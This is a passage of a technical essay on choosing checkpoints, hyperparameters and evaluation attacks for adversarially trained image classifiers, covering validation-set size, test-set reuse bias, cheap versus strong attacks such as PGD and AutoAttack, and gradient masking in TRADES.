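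The difference of 0.2 points is 20 test images. It could not have been negative, because 46.7% is by definition the lowest test error in the run, but it could easily have been larger. If the run's 200 or so checkpoints had all been equally good, with independent noise, the test-chosen one would have looked about 1.4 points better than the validation-chosen one. In reality, neighbouring checkpoints make mostly the same mistakes, and only those shortly after the learning rate drop have a realistic chance of being chosen.

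So 1,000 validation images are enough to avoid the eight-point loss from training too long, and picking one run's checkpoint on the test set has probably inflated a paper's reported accuracy by only a few tenths of a point. However, this evidence comes from one training run, without a grid of settings. Networks with different settings share fewer mistakes than neighbouring checkpoints do. If 27 settings were equally good and the noise in their scores had a correlation of 0.6, choosing among them on the test set would inflate the winner's score by about 0.6 points. Rice and colleagues also used the same attack for choosing and for scoring, so their experiment provides no evidence about the attack gap.

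The same paper's comparison of remedies for robust overfitting shows that a few tenths of a percentage point can matter. The researchers tuned the strength of each remedy and recorded the lowest test error of any checkpoint. Mixup, which trains on blends of two images, reached 46.3%, and weight decay reached 46.4%. Cutout, which blanks out part of each image, reached 46.7%, the same as plain training. Mixup's lead of 0.4 points over plain training is no more than one would expect from trying several strengths and choosing on the test set, and Rice and colleagues rightly did not present it as an improvement.

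One remedy, adding 500,000 extra images labeled by another classifier, clearly helped, lowering the best checkpoint's robust error to 40.2%. But robust error in the last epochs of that run averaged 47.1%, with a standard deviation of 4.3 points. Sampling noise on 10,000 images is far too small to explain this variation, so some checkpoints really were much better than others. A validation set is worth having here even if robust overfitting is mild, because without one the developer gets whatever the last epoch happens to produce.

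### What repeated testing can do in theory

The bias can be much larger when a developer uses the test scores to decide what to try next. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an extreme case, which is easy to work through with the 2,700 scores from the earlier grid.

Suppose a test has 10,000 images in two classes, and a contestant sees only the overall score of each submission. The contestant submits 2,700 lists of random guesses. The best one will score about 51.7%, which does little harm. But the contestant can also use the scores to find every list that is right less than half the time and reverse it. The lists are then right on about 50.4% of the images on average, and the contestant takes a majority vote of them on every image. On a typical image, the correct class gets about 11 votes more than half, with a standard deviation of 26, so it wins on about 66% of the images. On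 new images, the same procedure would be right half the time.

In general, the inflation grows roughly as $\sqrt{\ln k / n}$ for $k$ candidates fixed in advance and $n$ test images. If each candidate can depend on earlier scores, it can grow as $\sqrt{k/n}$. A researcher who keeps every small change that raised the test score accumulates weak information about the test labels, as a majority vote over random guesses does, even though nobody tunes a robust network by such a vote.

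Blum and Hardt propose a leaderboard that shows a new best score only when it beats the old one by a set margin and otherwise repeats the old score, so contestants learn nothing from tiny differences. A developer can apply the same rule privately, for example by deciding in advance to change a setting only for a gain of at least one point on the validation set.

*The Reusable Holdout* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proposes putting software between the researcher and the held-out data. The software computes each requested quantity on both the training data and the held-out data. If the two values differ by less than a slightly randomised threshold, it returns the training value. Otherwise it returns the held-out value with noise added, which it can do only a limited number of times. This method suits adversarial training poorly because, once robust overfitting begins, robust accuracy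 is far higher on the training images than on the held-out images at every checkpoint, so a single run could use up all the permitted held-out answers.

### Repeated testing in practice

Ordinary image classification is a good place to look for damage from tuning on test images, because researchers have compared networks on the same CIFAR-10 test set for many years. In *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018) collected a new test set, CIFAR-10.1, of about 2,000 images from the same source. Most networks were 4 to 10 percentage points less accurate on it. If tuning on the old test images had caused the drop, the newest networks should have lost the most, since they came after the most tuning. They lost less than the older ones, which suggests that the new images were a little harder.

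*Accuracy on the Line* (2021) repeated the comparison with many more classifiers and with CIFAR-10.2, another set of new images. On both sets, a straight line relating old accuracy to new accounted for more than 99% of the variation. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues (2019) studied more than a hundred competitions in which contestants could check their progress on one part of the test data, while the organisers kept another part for the final ranking. They found little sign of substantial overfitting. Part of the explanation is that networks tend to make the same mistakes, as Mania and colleagues found.

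Some researchers use the new images as a routine check that they haven't tuned to the test set. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) trained classifiers on adversarially altered images with labels that look wrong to a person, and also tested two of these classifiers on CIFAR-10.1. The classifiers got 44% and 55% right, more than expected from their CIFAR-10 scores and the usual linear relationship between accuracy on the two test sets.

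All of this concerns clean accuracy, and robust accuracy is noisier. On 10,000 images, the standard error is 0.5 percentage points for a network that gets half of them right and 0.2 for one that gets 95% right.

### Robust networks on new images

*RobustBench* (2020), the paper that introduced the leaderboard, measured its networks' robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.1 and other changed versions of the data, and found that it correlates highly with robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *OODRobustBench*, made the same comparison on a much larger scale, with 706 networks, most of them for CIFAR-10. About a quarter came from RobustBench and other published work, and the researchers trained the rest. They used a fast attack whose results were on average within 0.2 points of AutoAttack's.

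For networks trained against $\ell_2$ changes, a straight line accounted for 98% of the variation in robust accuracy on each of CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2. Under the $\ell_\infty$ threat model, the figure was above 90% for most kinds of new data. When Li, Wang and colleagues left out the weaker networks, the line fitted considerably worse for some kinds, such as images with added fog or noise, but not for CIFAR-10.1 or CIFAR-10.2.

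This makes it unlikely that years of tuning on CIFAR-10 have greatly changed the ranking of robust networks. The evidence is less useful for judging a small gain. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 ranged from 43% to 71% in the main comparison of published $\ell_\infty$ networks, and a straight line can fit such a wide range very well while missing individual networks by a point. Accuracy measured on 2,000 test images also has a standard error of about 1.1 points. The study was about what happens when the data change, so it did not include the direct test for adversarial training, which would compare networks tuned on the test set with networks tuned on separate images.

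### Test-set tuning in security research

Researchers often don't report how they tuned their models, so it is hard to establish how often they tune on the test set. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) checked 30 papers from the four leading security conferences, on subjects such as detecting malware and network intrusions, for ten common mistakes. One was "biased parameter selection", meaning that the final settings depend indirectly on the test set, for instance because the researchers chose hyperparameters or a detection threshold by test performance.

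Two reviewers read every paper, and a third helped settle disagreements. Each of the ten mistakes affected at least 17% of the papers, and every paper had at least three of them. Data snooping, a broader problem in which information from the test data or other data unavailable in practice influences the development of a model, was at least partly present in 73% of the papers. The reviewers often could not tell whether a paper had biased parameter selection, because it did not describe its hyperparameters or how the researchers had tuned them.

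Arp and colleagues also surveyed the researchers behind the 30 papers. Of the 49 who replied, 62% considered biased parameter selection easy to avoid. The recommended remedy is to choose the settings on a separate validation set. Strictly separating the data is enough for hyperparameters and thresholds, though most forms of data snooping are harder to eliminate.

These papers mostly build detectors, so a survey of adversarial training papers could find a different rate. But at least one prominent result in adversarial training, that of TRADES, depended on a checkpoint chosen on the test set, and Rice and colleagues ended their paper by urging others to use validation sets.

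### How many images to hold back

A larger validation set ranks candidates more reliably but leaves fewer images for training. To decide on a size, start with the smallest difference $\Delta$ that would be worth acting on. If two candidates differ in their results on a share $d$ of the images, then detecting a true difference of $\Delta$ at two standard errors takes about

$$n \approx \frac{4d}{\Delta^2}$$

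images. With $d = 10\%$, that is 4,000 images for a difference of one point and 16,000 for half a point. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so no reasonable validation set will settle differences of half a point.

Choosing the slightly worse of two similar candidates does little harm. In the earlier example, the true robustness of the 25 candidates has a standard deviation of one point, and the noise correlation is 0.8. If we ignore the attack gap, a perfect choice would be 1.97 points more robust than the average candidate. The table shows how much of this advantage a developer loses by choosing on a limited number of images.

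Rice and colleagues' experiment gives a rough estimate of how much robust error rises when some training images are left out. Going from 50,000 to 550,000 images lowered the best robust error by 6.5 points, or about 1.9 points per doubling. The estimate assumes that the same rate holds for small reductions.

| Images held back | Share of training images | Lost through imperfect choice (points) | Lost through less training data (points) |
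|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2% | 0.36 | 0.05 |
| 2,500 | 5% | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| 5,000 | 10% | 0.09 | 0.29 |

The total is between 0.3 and 0.4 points in every row, so the exact size of the validation set hardly matters within this range. The estimate for training data could be off by a factor of two or more, because the extra images had imperfect labels and the 40.2% was a minimum chosen on the test set. A validation set of 1,000 images is normally enough for choosing only a checkpoint. A grid with many similar candidates justifies several thousand, especially if the developer plans to retrain on all the data afterwards.

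Every candidate should be tested on the same validation images, so that the noise they share cancels out of the ranking. The attack has to be run separately on each candidate, because adversarial images made for one network are often much less effective against another. If training uses synthetic images or starts from a pretrained network, neither the image generator nor the pretrained network should have been trained on the validation set. Otherwise, candidates that rely more heavily on either one may score too well.

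A developer who cannot spare any training images could rank the candidates on CIFAR-10.2, which has 12,000 images. These images differ slightly from CIFAR-10's, so comparisons between candidates with similar accuracy will be less reliable. CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2 come from the same collection as the 500,000 extra images in Rice and colleagues' experiment, so anyone who trains on such images should check for duplicates first.

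### When to merge the validation images back

Once the settings are final, the developer can retrain on all 50,000 images and recover the few tenths of a point. This leaves no held-out images for choosing a checkpoint. The usual solution is to keep the same learning-rate schedule and stop at the epoch that was best in the earlier run. That is reasonable when the best checkpoint reliably comes just after a drop in the learning rate.

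Retraining this way is a bad idea when robust error varies a lot from epoch to epoch, as it did in the run with 500,000 extra images, because epoch 150 of the new run may be several points worse than epoch 150 of the old one. It is then safer to keep the network chosen on the validation set, or to return most of the validation images to the training set and keep 1,000 for choosing the checkpoint.

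The retrained network is a new candidate, so the old network's test score does not apply to it. Before looking at any test results, the developer should decide whether to merge the validation images into the training set. Training both versions and reporting the one that does better on the test set would bring back the bias that the validation set was meant to prevent. The same choice should apply to any baseline, because if one method trains on 50,000 images and the other on 45,000, part of the difference between their results comes from the data.

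### A separate validation set with a misleading attack

Brooks, Davel and Mouton (2025), in *Does simple trump complex?*, followed most of this advice. They compared two ways of training a network to keep its decision boundary away from the data: a simple loss function, to which they added various components, and a more elaborate method called DyART. They divided CIFAR-10's training images into 45,000 for training and 5,000 for validation. In each run they kept the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on 1,024 validation images under PGD-20. From each hyperparameter search they took the network with the highest validation accuracy under APGD-CE, the first of AutoAttack's four attacks, and then ran the whole of AutoAttack. (The caption of their results table describes the choice as based on the test set, which contradicts the text. This is the kind of ambiguity that made Arp and colleagues'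 review difficult.)

The best version of the simple method had 49.26% robust accuracy under APGD-CE, compared with 33.52% for DyART. Under AutoAttack, the simple method's accuracy fell to 0.13%, while DyART's was 33.24%. A larger validation set would not have revealed this drop if it were also evaluated with APGD-CE.

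## Choosing the attack that ranks the candidates

Brooks and colleagues would have noticed the problem if they had ranked their candidates with all of AutoAttack instead of APGD-CE alone, but AutoAttack takes far more computation. A developer therefore has to choose between a strong attack that is slow to run on every candidate and a weak one that may rank them incorrectly.

### What each attack costs

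Each PGD step takes a forward pass through the network to compute the output scores for an image and a backward pass to compute the gradient, so PGD-10 needs 20 passes per image and PGD-50 needs 100. AutoAttack needs 8,800 passes for an image that withstands all of its attacks, because it runs 1,900 gradient steps of two passes each and 5,000 queries of one pass each. If the first attack succeeds, the image takes only about 200 passes.

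This example uses a grid of 25 settings, each trained for 100 epochs on 45,000 images against PGD-7, with 5,000 images held back for validation. Training takes 16 passes per image per epoch, or 1.8 billion passes for the whole grid. The table assumes 50% robust accuracy for every candidate. Its AutoAttack count includes only the images that survive the attack, since the rest add very little to the total.

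| Selection attack | Forward passes, 25 final networks | Backward passes, 25 final networks | Share of training cost | Share if run on all 2,500 checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-10 | 1.25 million | 1.25 million | 0.1% | 14% |
| PGD-50 | 6.25 million | 6.25 million | 0.7% | 69% |
| AutoAttack | 431 million | 119 million | 31% | 3,100% |

By this count, AutoAttack takes 110 times as much computation as PGD-20. *Fast and Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with Minimum-Margin Attack* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives a figure of about 100.

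So a developer with enough compute to train the grid probably has enough to run AutoAttack on one network per setting. Running it on every checkpoint would take 31 times as much compute as the training. The only practical way to choose checkpoints is therefore to use an attack that needs little compute.

### Cheaper strong attacks

Most of AutoAttack's running time goes to images that it never breaks. *Revisiting DeepFool* (2023) identifies the targeted version of APGD as the main bottleneck and runs a fast attack before the usual four, which makes the whole sequence up to twice as fast without weakening it. But this saves time only on images that the fast attack breaks, so it should help less with a robust network.

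Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack*, give up on the hard images instead. Before each restart, their attack sorts the images by loss and drops those with the lowest, which are the least likely to yield adversarial examples. It also records which starting directions led to adversarial examples for this network and begins later attempts in similar directions. On nearly 50 defences, it used about a tenth as many iterations as existing methods and always measured lower robust accuracy. Gao and colleagues' attack saves time by targeting only some of the wrong classes. It gives results comparable to AutoAttack's in 3% of the time, which would be about 1% of the training time for the 25 networks above.

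Another option is to run less of AutoAttack. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) used a fixed quarter of the CIFAR test images, left out FAB and cut the gradient attacks from 100 steps to 40. If Square Attack kept its usual 5,000 queries, this takes about 15% as many passes as full AutoAttack, and most of the reduction comes from using fewer images. Wang reports accuracies about 0.5 points higher than those on RobustBench. The leaderboard's top network, for example, scored 74.1% instead of 73.71%. With 2,500 images the standard error is 0.9 points, so the choice of images could explain this difference as easily as the weaker attack.

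Wang argues that the comparisons between networks are still fair because all of them went through the same evaluation. That is right if the reduced attack overstates every network by about the same amount. It is less certain for Wang's own classifier, which contains abrupt switches that make its gradients unreliable. (To compensate, Wang also attacked smoother stand-ins for it and tried the resulting images on the real one.)

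### How well the rankings agree

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Robust NAS under adversarial training*, provide the strongest evidence for using attacks that need little compute. They trained 6,466 small networks with different architectures against PGD-7, on three datasets and with three seeds each, using about 107,000 GPU hours. On CIFAR-10, FGSM and PGD-20 ranked the networks almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.998 (1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship).

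They also simulated searches in which an algorithm could look up only 150 scores. The best algorithm found networks with an average PGD-20 accuracy of 48.1%, whether it searched using FGSM or PGD-20 scores. The network with the best average robustness in the whole collection had 48.2%.

However, these architectures were easy to rank. Clean accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.985 with PGD-20 accuracy, so some architectures were better than others with or without an attack. Wu and colleagues also trained them all with the same learning rate, weight decay and attack, whereas a developer who tunes those settings may happen to choose a value that causes gradient masking. And since FGSM and PGD both follow the cross-entropy gradient, masking that weakens one may well weaken the other.

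Agreement between attacks is much worse for networks without adversarial training. *Neural Architecture Design and Robustness* (2023) tested the same architectures after ordinary training and found a correlation of only 0.487 between FGSM and PGD. Changing the attack altered the ranking more than changing the perturbation size did. In *On Adversarial Robustness* (2020), architectures found by automated search were more robust than hand-designed ones under FGSM on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but less robust under PGD and APGD.

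*Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025) compared a low-compute protocol with AutoAttack. It scored 326 ImageNet classifiers, most of them without adversarial training, by a combination of FGSM and PGD accuracy, relative to clean accuracy. Nearly all the conclusions about groups of models, such as the benefit of adversarial training, stayed the same under AutoAttack. But the order of individual models changed substantially, with a rank correlation of 0.64 between the two protocols. This is partly because AutoAttack reduced the average score from 0.20 to 0.04, and the order of models with almost no robustness means little.

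One group result shows the risk of tuning training settings with the low-compute protocol. Under that protocol, networks trained for 600 epochs with a modern recipe but without adversarial examples scored 0.47, and adversarially trained networks scored 0.52. Under AutoAttack, the scores were 0.05 and 0.68. The rise from 0.52 to 0.68 would be impossible if both protocols had used the same perturbation limit and images, so they presumably differed in something besides the strength of the attack. That difference doesn't make the 600-epoch networks' score of 0.47 credible, because the same change of protocol reduced it to 0.05.

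For tuning a loss weight, *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?* (2020) has more relevant data. It gives the CIFAR-10 accuracy of networks with three widths and three loss weights under PGD, FAB, Square Attack and C&W. (C&W, short for Carlini and Wagner, tries to raise a wrong class's logit above the right one instead of raising the cross-entropy.)

| Width | Loss weight | PGD (%) | C&W (%) | FAB (%) | Square (%) |
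|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 47.92 | 44.95 | 44.31 | 49.25 |
| 1 | 12 | 47.91 | 44.24 | 43.71 | 47.75 |
| 1 | 18 | 46.92 | 43.48 | 43.00 | 46.01 |
| 5 | 6 | 54.50 | 53.14 | 52.13 | 56.79 |
| 5 | 12 | 55.56 | 53.28 | 52.55 | 56.88 |
| 5 | 18 | 55.21 | 52.64 | 52.18 | 56.31 |
| 10 | 6 | 54.23 | 54.02 | 52.68 | 57.64 |
| 10 | 12 | 55.80 | 54.41 | 53.57 | 57.72 |
| 10 | 18 | 56.29 | 54.57 | 54.06 | 58.04 |

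At each width, the same weight ranks first under all four attacks: 6 for the narrowest network, 12 for the middle one and 18 for the widest. A developer using only PGD would have chosen correctly all three times, though once by a margin of a single test image.

But PGD makes large weights look better than the other attacks do. For the widest network, raising the weight from 6 to 18 gains 2.1 points under PGD, 1.4 under FAB and 0.4 under Square Attack. For the middle one, a weight of 18 is 0.7 points better than 6 under PGD, but 0.5 points worse under C&W and Square Attack. At every width, accuracy is higher under PGD than under FAB, the strongest of the four attacks here, and the difference is 0.3 to 0.7 points larger at weight 18 than at weight 6. PGD's attack gap therefore seems to increase with the weight, so when ranking by PGD selects the wrong weight, it will probably be too large.

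### Cheaper attacks during training

Training uses most of the compute in a search, and the training attack uses most of the compute in training. In *Hyper-parameter Tuning for Adversarially Robust Models*, Mendes, Romano and Garlan (2023) investigated whether training against an attack that needs little compute can show which settings would work best with one that needs more. They tried 19,208 configurations on ImageNet, SVHN and CIFAR-10, which took about 50,000 GPU hours. They trained with 1, 5, 10 or 20 PGD steps (one step is equivalent to FGSM) for up to 16 epochs.

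They then calculated how well the errors from training with fewer attack steps correlated with those from PGD-20 training across settings. On ImageNet, the correlation was above 95% for every training attack. On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, it was always above 80% with 5 or 10 steps, and usually above 90%. FGSM's correlation was also above 90% on CIFAR-10, but on SVHN it was about 70% with a perturbation limit of 4/255 and as low as 53% with larger limits. FGSM training is prone to catastrophic overfitting, so a setting that works well with PGD-20 can collapse with FGSM.

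Mendes and colleagues varied the number of PGD steps in training, so every comparison is between different networks. They define adversarial error as the error on adversarially perturbed inputs, but they don't name the attack that produced those inputs. They may have scored each network under its own training attack or all of them under the same one. Either way, they did not compare two scoring attacks on the same networks, so their result is not evidence that PGD-5 and PGD-20 rank finished networks in the same order. They also did not use AutoAttack.

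The correlations also cover good and bad settings together. If the correlation is 90% over a grid that includes some terrible learning rates, it could still be much lower among the five best candidates.

On ImageNet, training with FGSM instead of PGD-20 still reduced training time by a median of 54%, and training with PGD-5 reduced it by 42%. Mendes and colleagues gave the option of using weaker attacks to taKG, an optimiser that decides which setting to try next and how much computation to use on it. On SVHN, it found equally good settings 2.1 times as fast as when it could only reduce the number of epochs, and 3.7 times as fast as HyperBand, a method that drops weak settings early. On CIFAR-10, it needed 22 hours instead of 32. Varying only the number of PGD steps worked less well than varying only the number of epochs.

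Mendes and colleagues trained most of their networks normally first and adversarially afterwards, and they recommend tuning the learning rate, momentum and batch size separately for the two phases. The best separate settings lowered adversarial error by a relative 5% on average compared with the best shared settings. But separate tuning raises the number of configurations from 320 to 2,560 and still includes all the shared ones, so the lowest measured error could not rise. Some of the 5% reduction may therefore be selection bias.

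### Matching the attack to the threat model

An attack can also rank candidates wrongly because it doesn't match the threat model the developer cares about. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, trained two small networks on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of greyscale clothing images, one with a perturbation limit of 0.1 and the other with 0.2. Under PGD-20 with a limit of 0.1, their robust accuracies were 73.0% and 75.3%, respectively. With a limit of 0.2, they were 8.4% and 68.2%. If the threat model allows 0.2, a developer who selects at 0.1 to keep the attack mild would see a gap of about 2 points instead of about 60.

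Durgule also found that the two networks had similar average loss under attack and concluded that loss is a poor guide to robustness. However, Durgule measured loss at a limit of 0.1, where the networks' accuracies are also similar, so loss might have separated them at 0.2. Robust accuracy is still the safer criterion because it is what the developer wants to know.

The attacker's access to the network can matter more than the size of the perturbation. In *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, Zimmer and Karame (2025) studied two kinds of attacker who cannot see a network's weights. In a transfer attack, the attacker makes adversarial images for other networks and hopes they also fool the target. In a query attack, the attacker sends images to the target and uses its outputs to improve them. Zimmer and Karame represented the first with an attack built on ten other networks and the second with Square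 Attack limited to 500 queries. They used 1,000 test images and a perturbation limit of 8/255.

They trained CIFAR-10 networks with 15 different learning rates. The table shows some of the results for a single network and for an ensemble that averages the outputs of three networks, each trained on a third of the data.

| Learning rate | Single: clean (%) | Single: transfer (%) | Single: query (%) | Ensemble: clean (%) | Ensemble: transfer (%) | Ensemble: query (%) |
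|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 83 | 48 | 13 | 75 | 62 | 20 |
| 0.001 | 89 | 31 | 20 | 83 | 66 | 32 |
| 0.01 | 93 | 1 | 22 | 90 | 30 | 36 |
| 0.1 | 95 | 0 | 26 | 92 | 7 | 48 |
| 0.4 | 93 | 0 | 26 | 92 | 2 | 44 |

Lowering the learning rate improved accuracy under transfer attacks by up to 64 percentage points, and raising it improved accuracy under query attacks by up to 28. Both figures come from the ensemble. For the single network, choosing the learning rate by accuracy under the transfer attack would give 0.0002, while choosing it by accuracy under the query attack would give 0.08, 400 times higher. On ImageNet, the best learning rates under the two attacks were also at opposite ends of the range.

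Zimmer and Karame attribute this to smoothness, meaning how slowly the gradient of the loss changes as the image changes. With a high learning rate, training steps overshoot narrow valleys of the loss, so training tends to find solutions where the loss curves gently as a function of the weights. Such networks also tend to be smoother as functions of the image, which they confirmed on 100 images.

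Smoothness helps against query attacks. Let $g$ be the gradient at an image, $c$ the increase in loss needed to change the decision and $\sigma$ the largest curvature of the loss. Then any successful change $\delta$ must satisfy

$$\|\delta\| \;\ge\; \frac{c}{\|g\|} - 2\sigma\frac{c^2}{\|g\|^3}.$$

The greater the curvature, the smaller the change that this bound can rule out.

The success of a transfer attack depends on how closely the target's gradients match those of the attacker's own networks, which are usually smooth. Zimmer and Karame found that with high learning rates, the typical cosine similarity between the two gradients was about 0.25 (1 would mean the same direction). With low rates it fell towards zero, so a change that fooled the attacker's networks was in a direction nearly irrelevant to the target.

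They also present a formula for the highest possible chance of transfer and conclude that this maximum falls as the target becomes less smooth. But in the formula, more curvature in the target raises the maximum if everything else stays the same. The conclusion holds only if the drop in gradient similarity outweighs this effect, so the measurements support the conclusion better than the formula does.

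To find settings that work against both attackers, Zimmer and Karame used NSGA-II, a genetic algorithm that repeatedly combines and mutates the best settings so far. They used it to try 100 combinations of learning rate, weight decay, momentum and batch size, aiming to maximize both clean accuracy and the lower of the two robust accuracies. The result is a set of compromises in which no setting beats another on both measures.

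For a single network, the best compromise had 87% clean accuracy, 51% under the transfer attack and 30% under the query attack. The settings in the earlier experiments averaged 92%, 8% and 28%. The 43-point gain against transfer attacks is far too large to be luck. The two-point gain against query attacks is about what picking the best of 100 equally good candidates on 1,000 images would produce.

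An attacker who can try both methods needs only one of them to work on each image, so accuracy against that attacker can be lower than accuracy against either method alone. If the 30% of images that survived the query attack were all among the 49% that fell to the transfer attack, accuracy would be zero. A developer who combines selection attacks should therefore do as AutoAttack does and count an image as correct only if it survives every attack.

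None of the networks that Zimmer and Karame tuned were adversarially trained. They included adversarially trained networks only for comparison, and these beat the best single network by 18 points under the transfer attack and 38 under the query attack. Whether the learning rate has opposite effects in adversarial training is therefore an open question. But a developer who wants a network to withstand attackers with full access shouldn't choose its learning rate by a transfer attack.

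### Screening first, then re-ranking

A developer can get most of the benefit of a strong attack without running it on every candidate. The usual approach is to rank all the candidates with an attack that takes little compute, then run a strong attack on the top-ranked ones and choose among them by the new scores.

How many of the top candidates to re-rank with the strong attack depends on how well it agrees with the fast one. Suppose the strong-attack scores of $k$ candidates have standard deviation $s$ and correlation $r$ with the fast-attack scores, and both sets of scores are roughly normal. On average, the best candidate scores $e_k s$ above the mean under the strong attack, while the candidate with the highest fast-attack score is only $r e_k s$ above it. Choosing by the fast attack alone therefore loses $(1-r)\,e_k s$ on average. The table gives this loss for 25 candidates with $s$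 equal to one point, and approximate losses when the developer re-ranks the top five or ten.

| Correlation | Cheap attack only (points lost) | Re-rank top 5 (points lost) | Re-rank top 10 (points lost) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.02 | under 0.01 |
| 0.8 | 0.39 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| 0.53 | 0.93 | 0.22 | 0.07 |

Re-ranking five candidates is enough if the correlation is 0.8 or more. Even at 0.53, re-ranking ten reduces the loss to less than a tenth of a point. These figures don't apply when a few candidates mask their gradients, because the faster attack's scores are then far from normally distributed and those candidates may take all of the top five places.

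The developer can use a stopping rule that doesn't depend on the correlation. If an image counts as robust only when it survives both attacks, a candidate's combined score can never be higher than its fast-attack score on the same images. So once one candidate has a combined score of 50%, the developer can drop any other whose fast-attack score is below 50%, because it cannot win. If candidates that mask gradients fill the top places, their combined scores will be low, and the developer will have to keep testing further down the list.

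For the grid of 25 settings, the procedure could look like this:

1. Score every checkpoint with PGD-10 on the same 1,000 validation images and keep the best one from each run.
2. Score these 25 networks with PGD-10 on all 5,000 validation images.
3. Run the strong attack on the top five, using the same 5,000 images and counting only those that survive both attacks.
4. Continue down the list until the next cheap score is below the best combined score.

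With AutoAttack as the strong attack, the first three steps take about 160 million passes, or 9% of the compute used for training. Each further candidate adds about 1.2%. If all 25 candidates are within two or three points of each other, the rule may exclude very few. The developer can then switch to one of the faster strong attacks, or stop after ten candidates and accept the small expected loss shown in the table.

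The second attack should differ from the first in kind as well as in strength. PGD-50 uses the same loss and gradients as PGD-10, so if a gradient has rounded to zero, 40 more steps will not restore it. An attack with a different loss, such as targeted APGD-DLR, or one without gradients, such as Square Attack, is more likely to find adversarial examples that PGD-10 missed. If a developer has time to add only one test to PGD-10, running one of these attacks on a few hundred images will usually reveal more than running another 40 PGD steps on all 5,000.

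## Settings that win by defeating the attack

Adversarial training lowers the loss on the images that the training attack produces. A network can achieve this by classifying attacked images correctly, or by changing so that the attack no longer finds the images the network still misclassifies. The second outcome is called gradient masking, and some settings produce it far more often than others. Both kinds of network score high against a selection attack that works much like the training attack.

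### Two runs with the same settings

TRADES is the best-documented case. Li and colleagues used it to train small networks on CIFAR-100, with a loss weight $\beta$ of 3, a batch size of 256 and a constant learning rate of 0.1. From each run they kept the checkpoint with the highest PGD-10 accuracy on validation images. The table compares two runs that differ only in their random seed.

| Attack | Regular run (%) | Unstable run (%) |
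|---|---|---|
| None | 53.63 | 55.93 |
| PGD-10 | 24.41 | 28.72 |
| APGD-CE | 23.93 | 19.24 |
| APGD-DLR | 21.28 | 18.85 |
| FAB | 21.67 | 19.20 |
| Square Attack | 24.26 | 12.15 |
| AutoAttack | 20.27 | 10.42 |

The unstable run scores 4.3 points higher than the other run under PGD-10, although its accuracy under AutoAttack is only about half as high. Its clean accuracy is also higher, so a developer who checks only PGD-10 and clean accuracy would conclude that the unstable run is better.

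APGD-CE already ranks the two runs correctly, but the unstable run's accuracy is still nearly nine points higher under APGD-CE than under AutoAttack. Most of that gap comes from Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients.

### How often it happens

Li and colleagues then repeated the training ten times for each of 15 settings. They called a run unstable if its PGD-10 accuracy was at least eight points higher than its Square Attack accuracy. The table gives the number of unstable runs out of ten.

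| $\beta$ | Batch 128, rate 0.01 | Batch 128, rate 0.05 | Batch 128, rate 0.1 | Batch 256, rate 0.1 | Batch 512, rate 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Of the 150 runs, 79 were unstable: all 50 with $\beta = 1$, 27 with $\beta = 3$, and 2 with $\beta = 6$. Small batches and high learning rates also made instability more likely, possibly because both make individual training steps noisier. A zero in the table does not prove that a setting is safe, since a setting that is unstable in a quarter of runs would still produce ten stable runs out of ten about 6% of the time.

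The number of classes also seems to matter. With a batch size of 256 on CIFAR-10, one run in six was unstable at $\beta = 1$ and none were at higher weights. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, all three runs at $\beta = 3$ were unstable. A developer who has used $\beta = 3$ on CIFAR-10 without trouble could therefore find it unstable on another dataset.

Choosing the best of several seeds makes this much worse, even though extra seeds are meant to protect against flukes. At $\beta = 3$ with a batch size of 256, unstable runs averaged 27.6% accuracy under PGD-10 and regular ones 24.4%, so a developer will usually select an unstable run if there is one. If each run has a 70% chance of being unstable, the chance that at least one of five is unstable is $1 - 0.3^5$, or 99.8%. If each has only a 10% chance, it is still 41%.

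### What this does to the choice of loss weight

Those experiments used a constant learning rate, which few people use in practice. Li and colleagues also trained three CIFAR-100 networks for each weight with a learning rate that fell tenfold at epochs 100 and 150. The last two columns of the table show the average of clean and robust accuracy, which a developer who cares about both might use.

| $\beta$ | Clean (%) | PGD-10 (%) | AutoAttack (%) | Mean of clean and PGD-10 | Mean of clean and AutoAttack |
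|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.7 | 28.8 | 4.8 | **45.8** | 33.8 |
| 3 | 58.6 | 28.5 | 22.9 | 43.5 | **40.7** |
| 6 | 55.7 | 29.4 | 24.4 | 42.6 | 40.1 |

With PGD-10 in the average, $\beta = 1$ scores highest by more than two points. Replacing PGD-10 with AutoAttack puts $\beta = 3$ first and $\beta = 1$ last by a wide margin. The three networks have almost the same accuracy under PGD-10, so the choice depends on clean accuracy, which is highest for the $\beta = 1$ network even though it has almost no robustness.

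A developer who ignored clean accuracy and ranked by PGD-10 alone would choose $\beta = 6$. Ranking by AutoAttack gives the same choice. But the PGD-10 result depends on averaging three runs. Single runs at $\beta = 1$ varied by 1.8 points under PGD-10, three times the difference between the averages for $\beta = 1$ and $\beta = 6$. With one run per weight, $\beta = 1$ would beat $\beta = 6$ a little over a third of the time.

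The choice between 3 and 6 matters much less. Their averages with AutoAttack differ by 0.7 points, which is hard to distinguish from noise with only three runs per setting.

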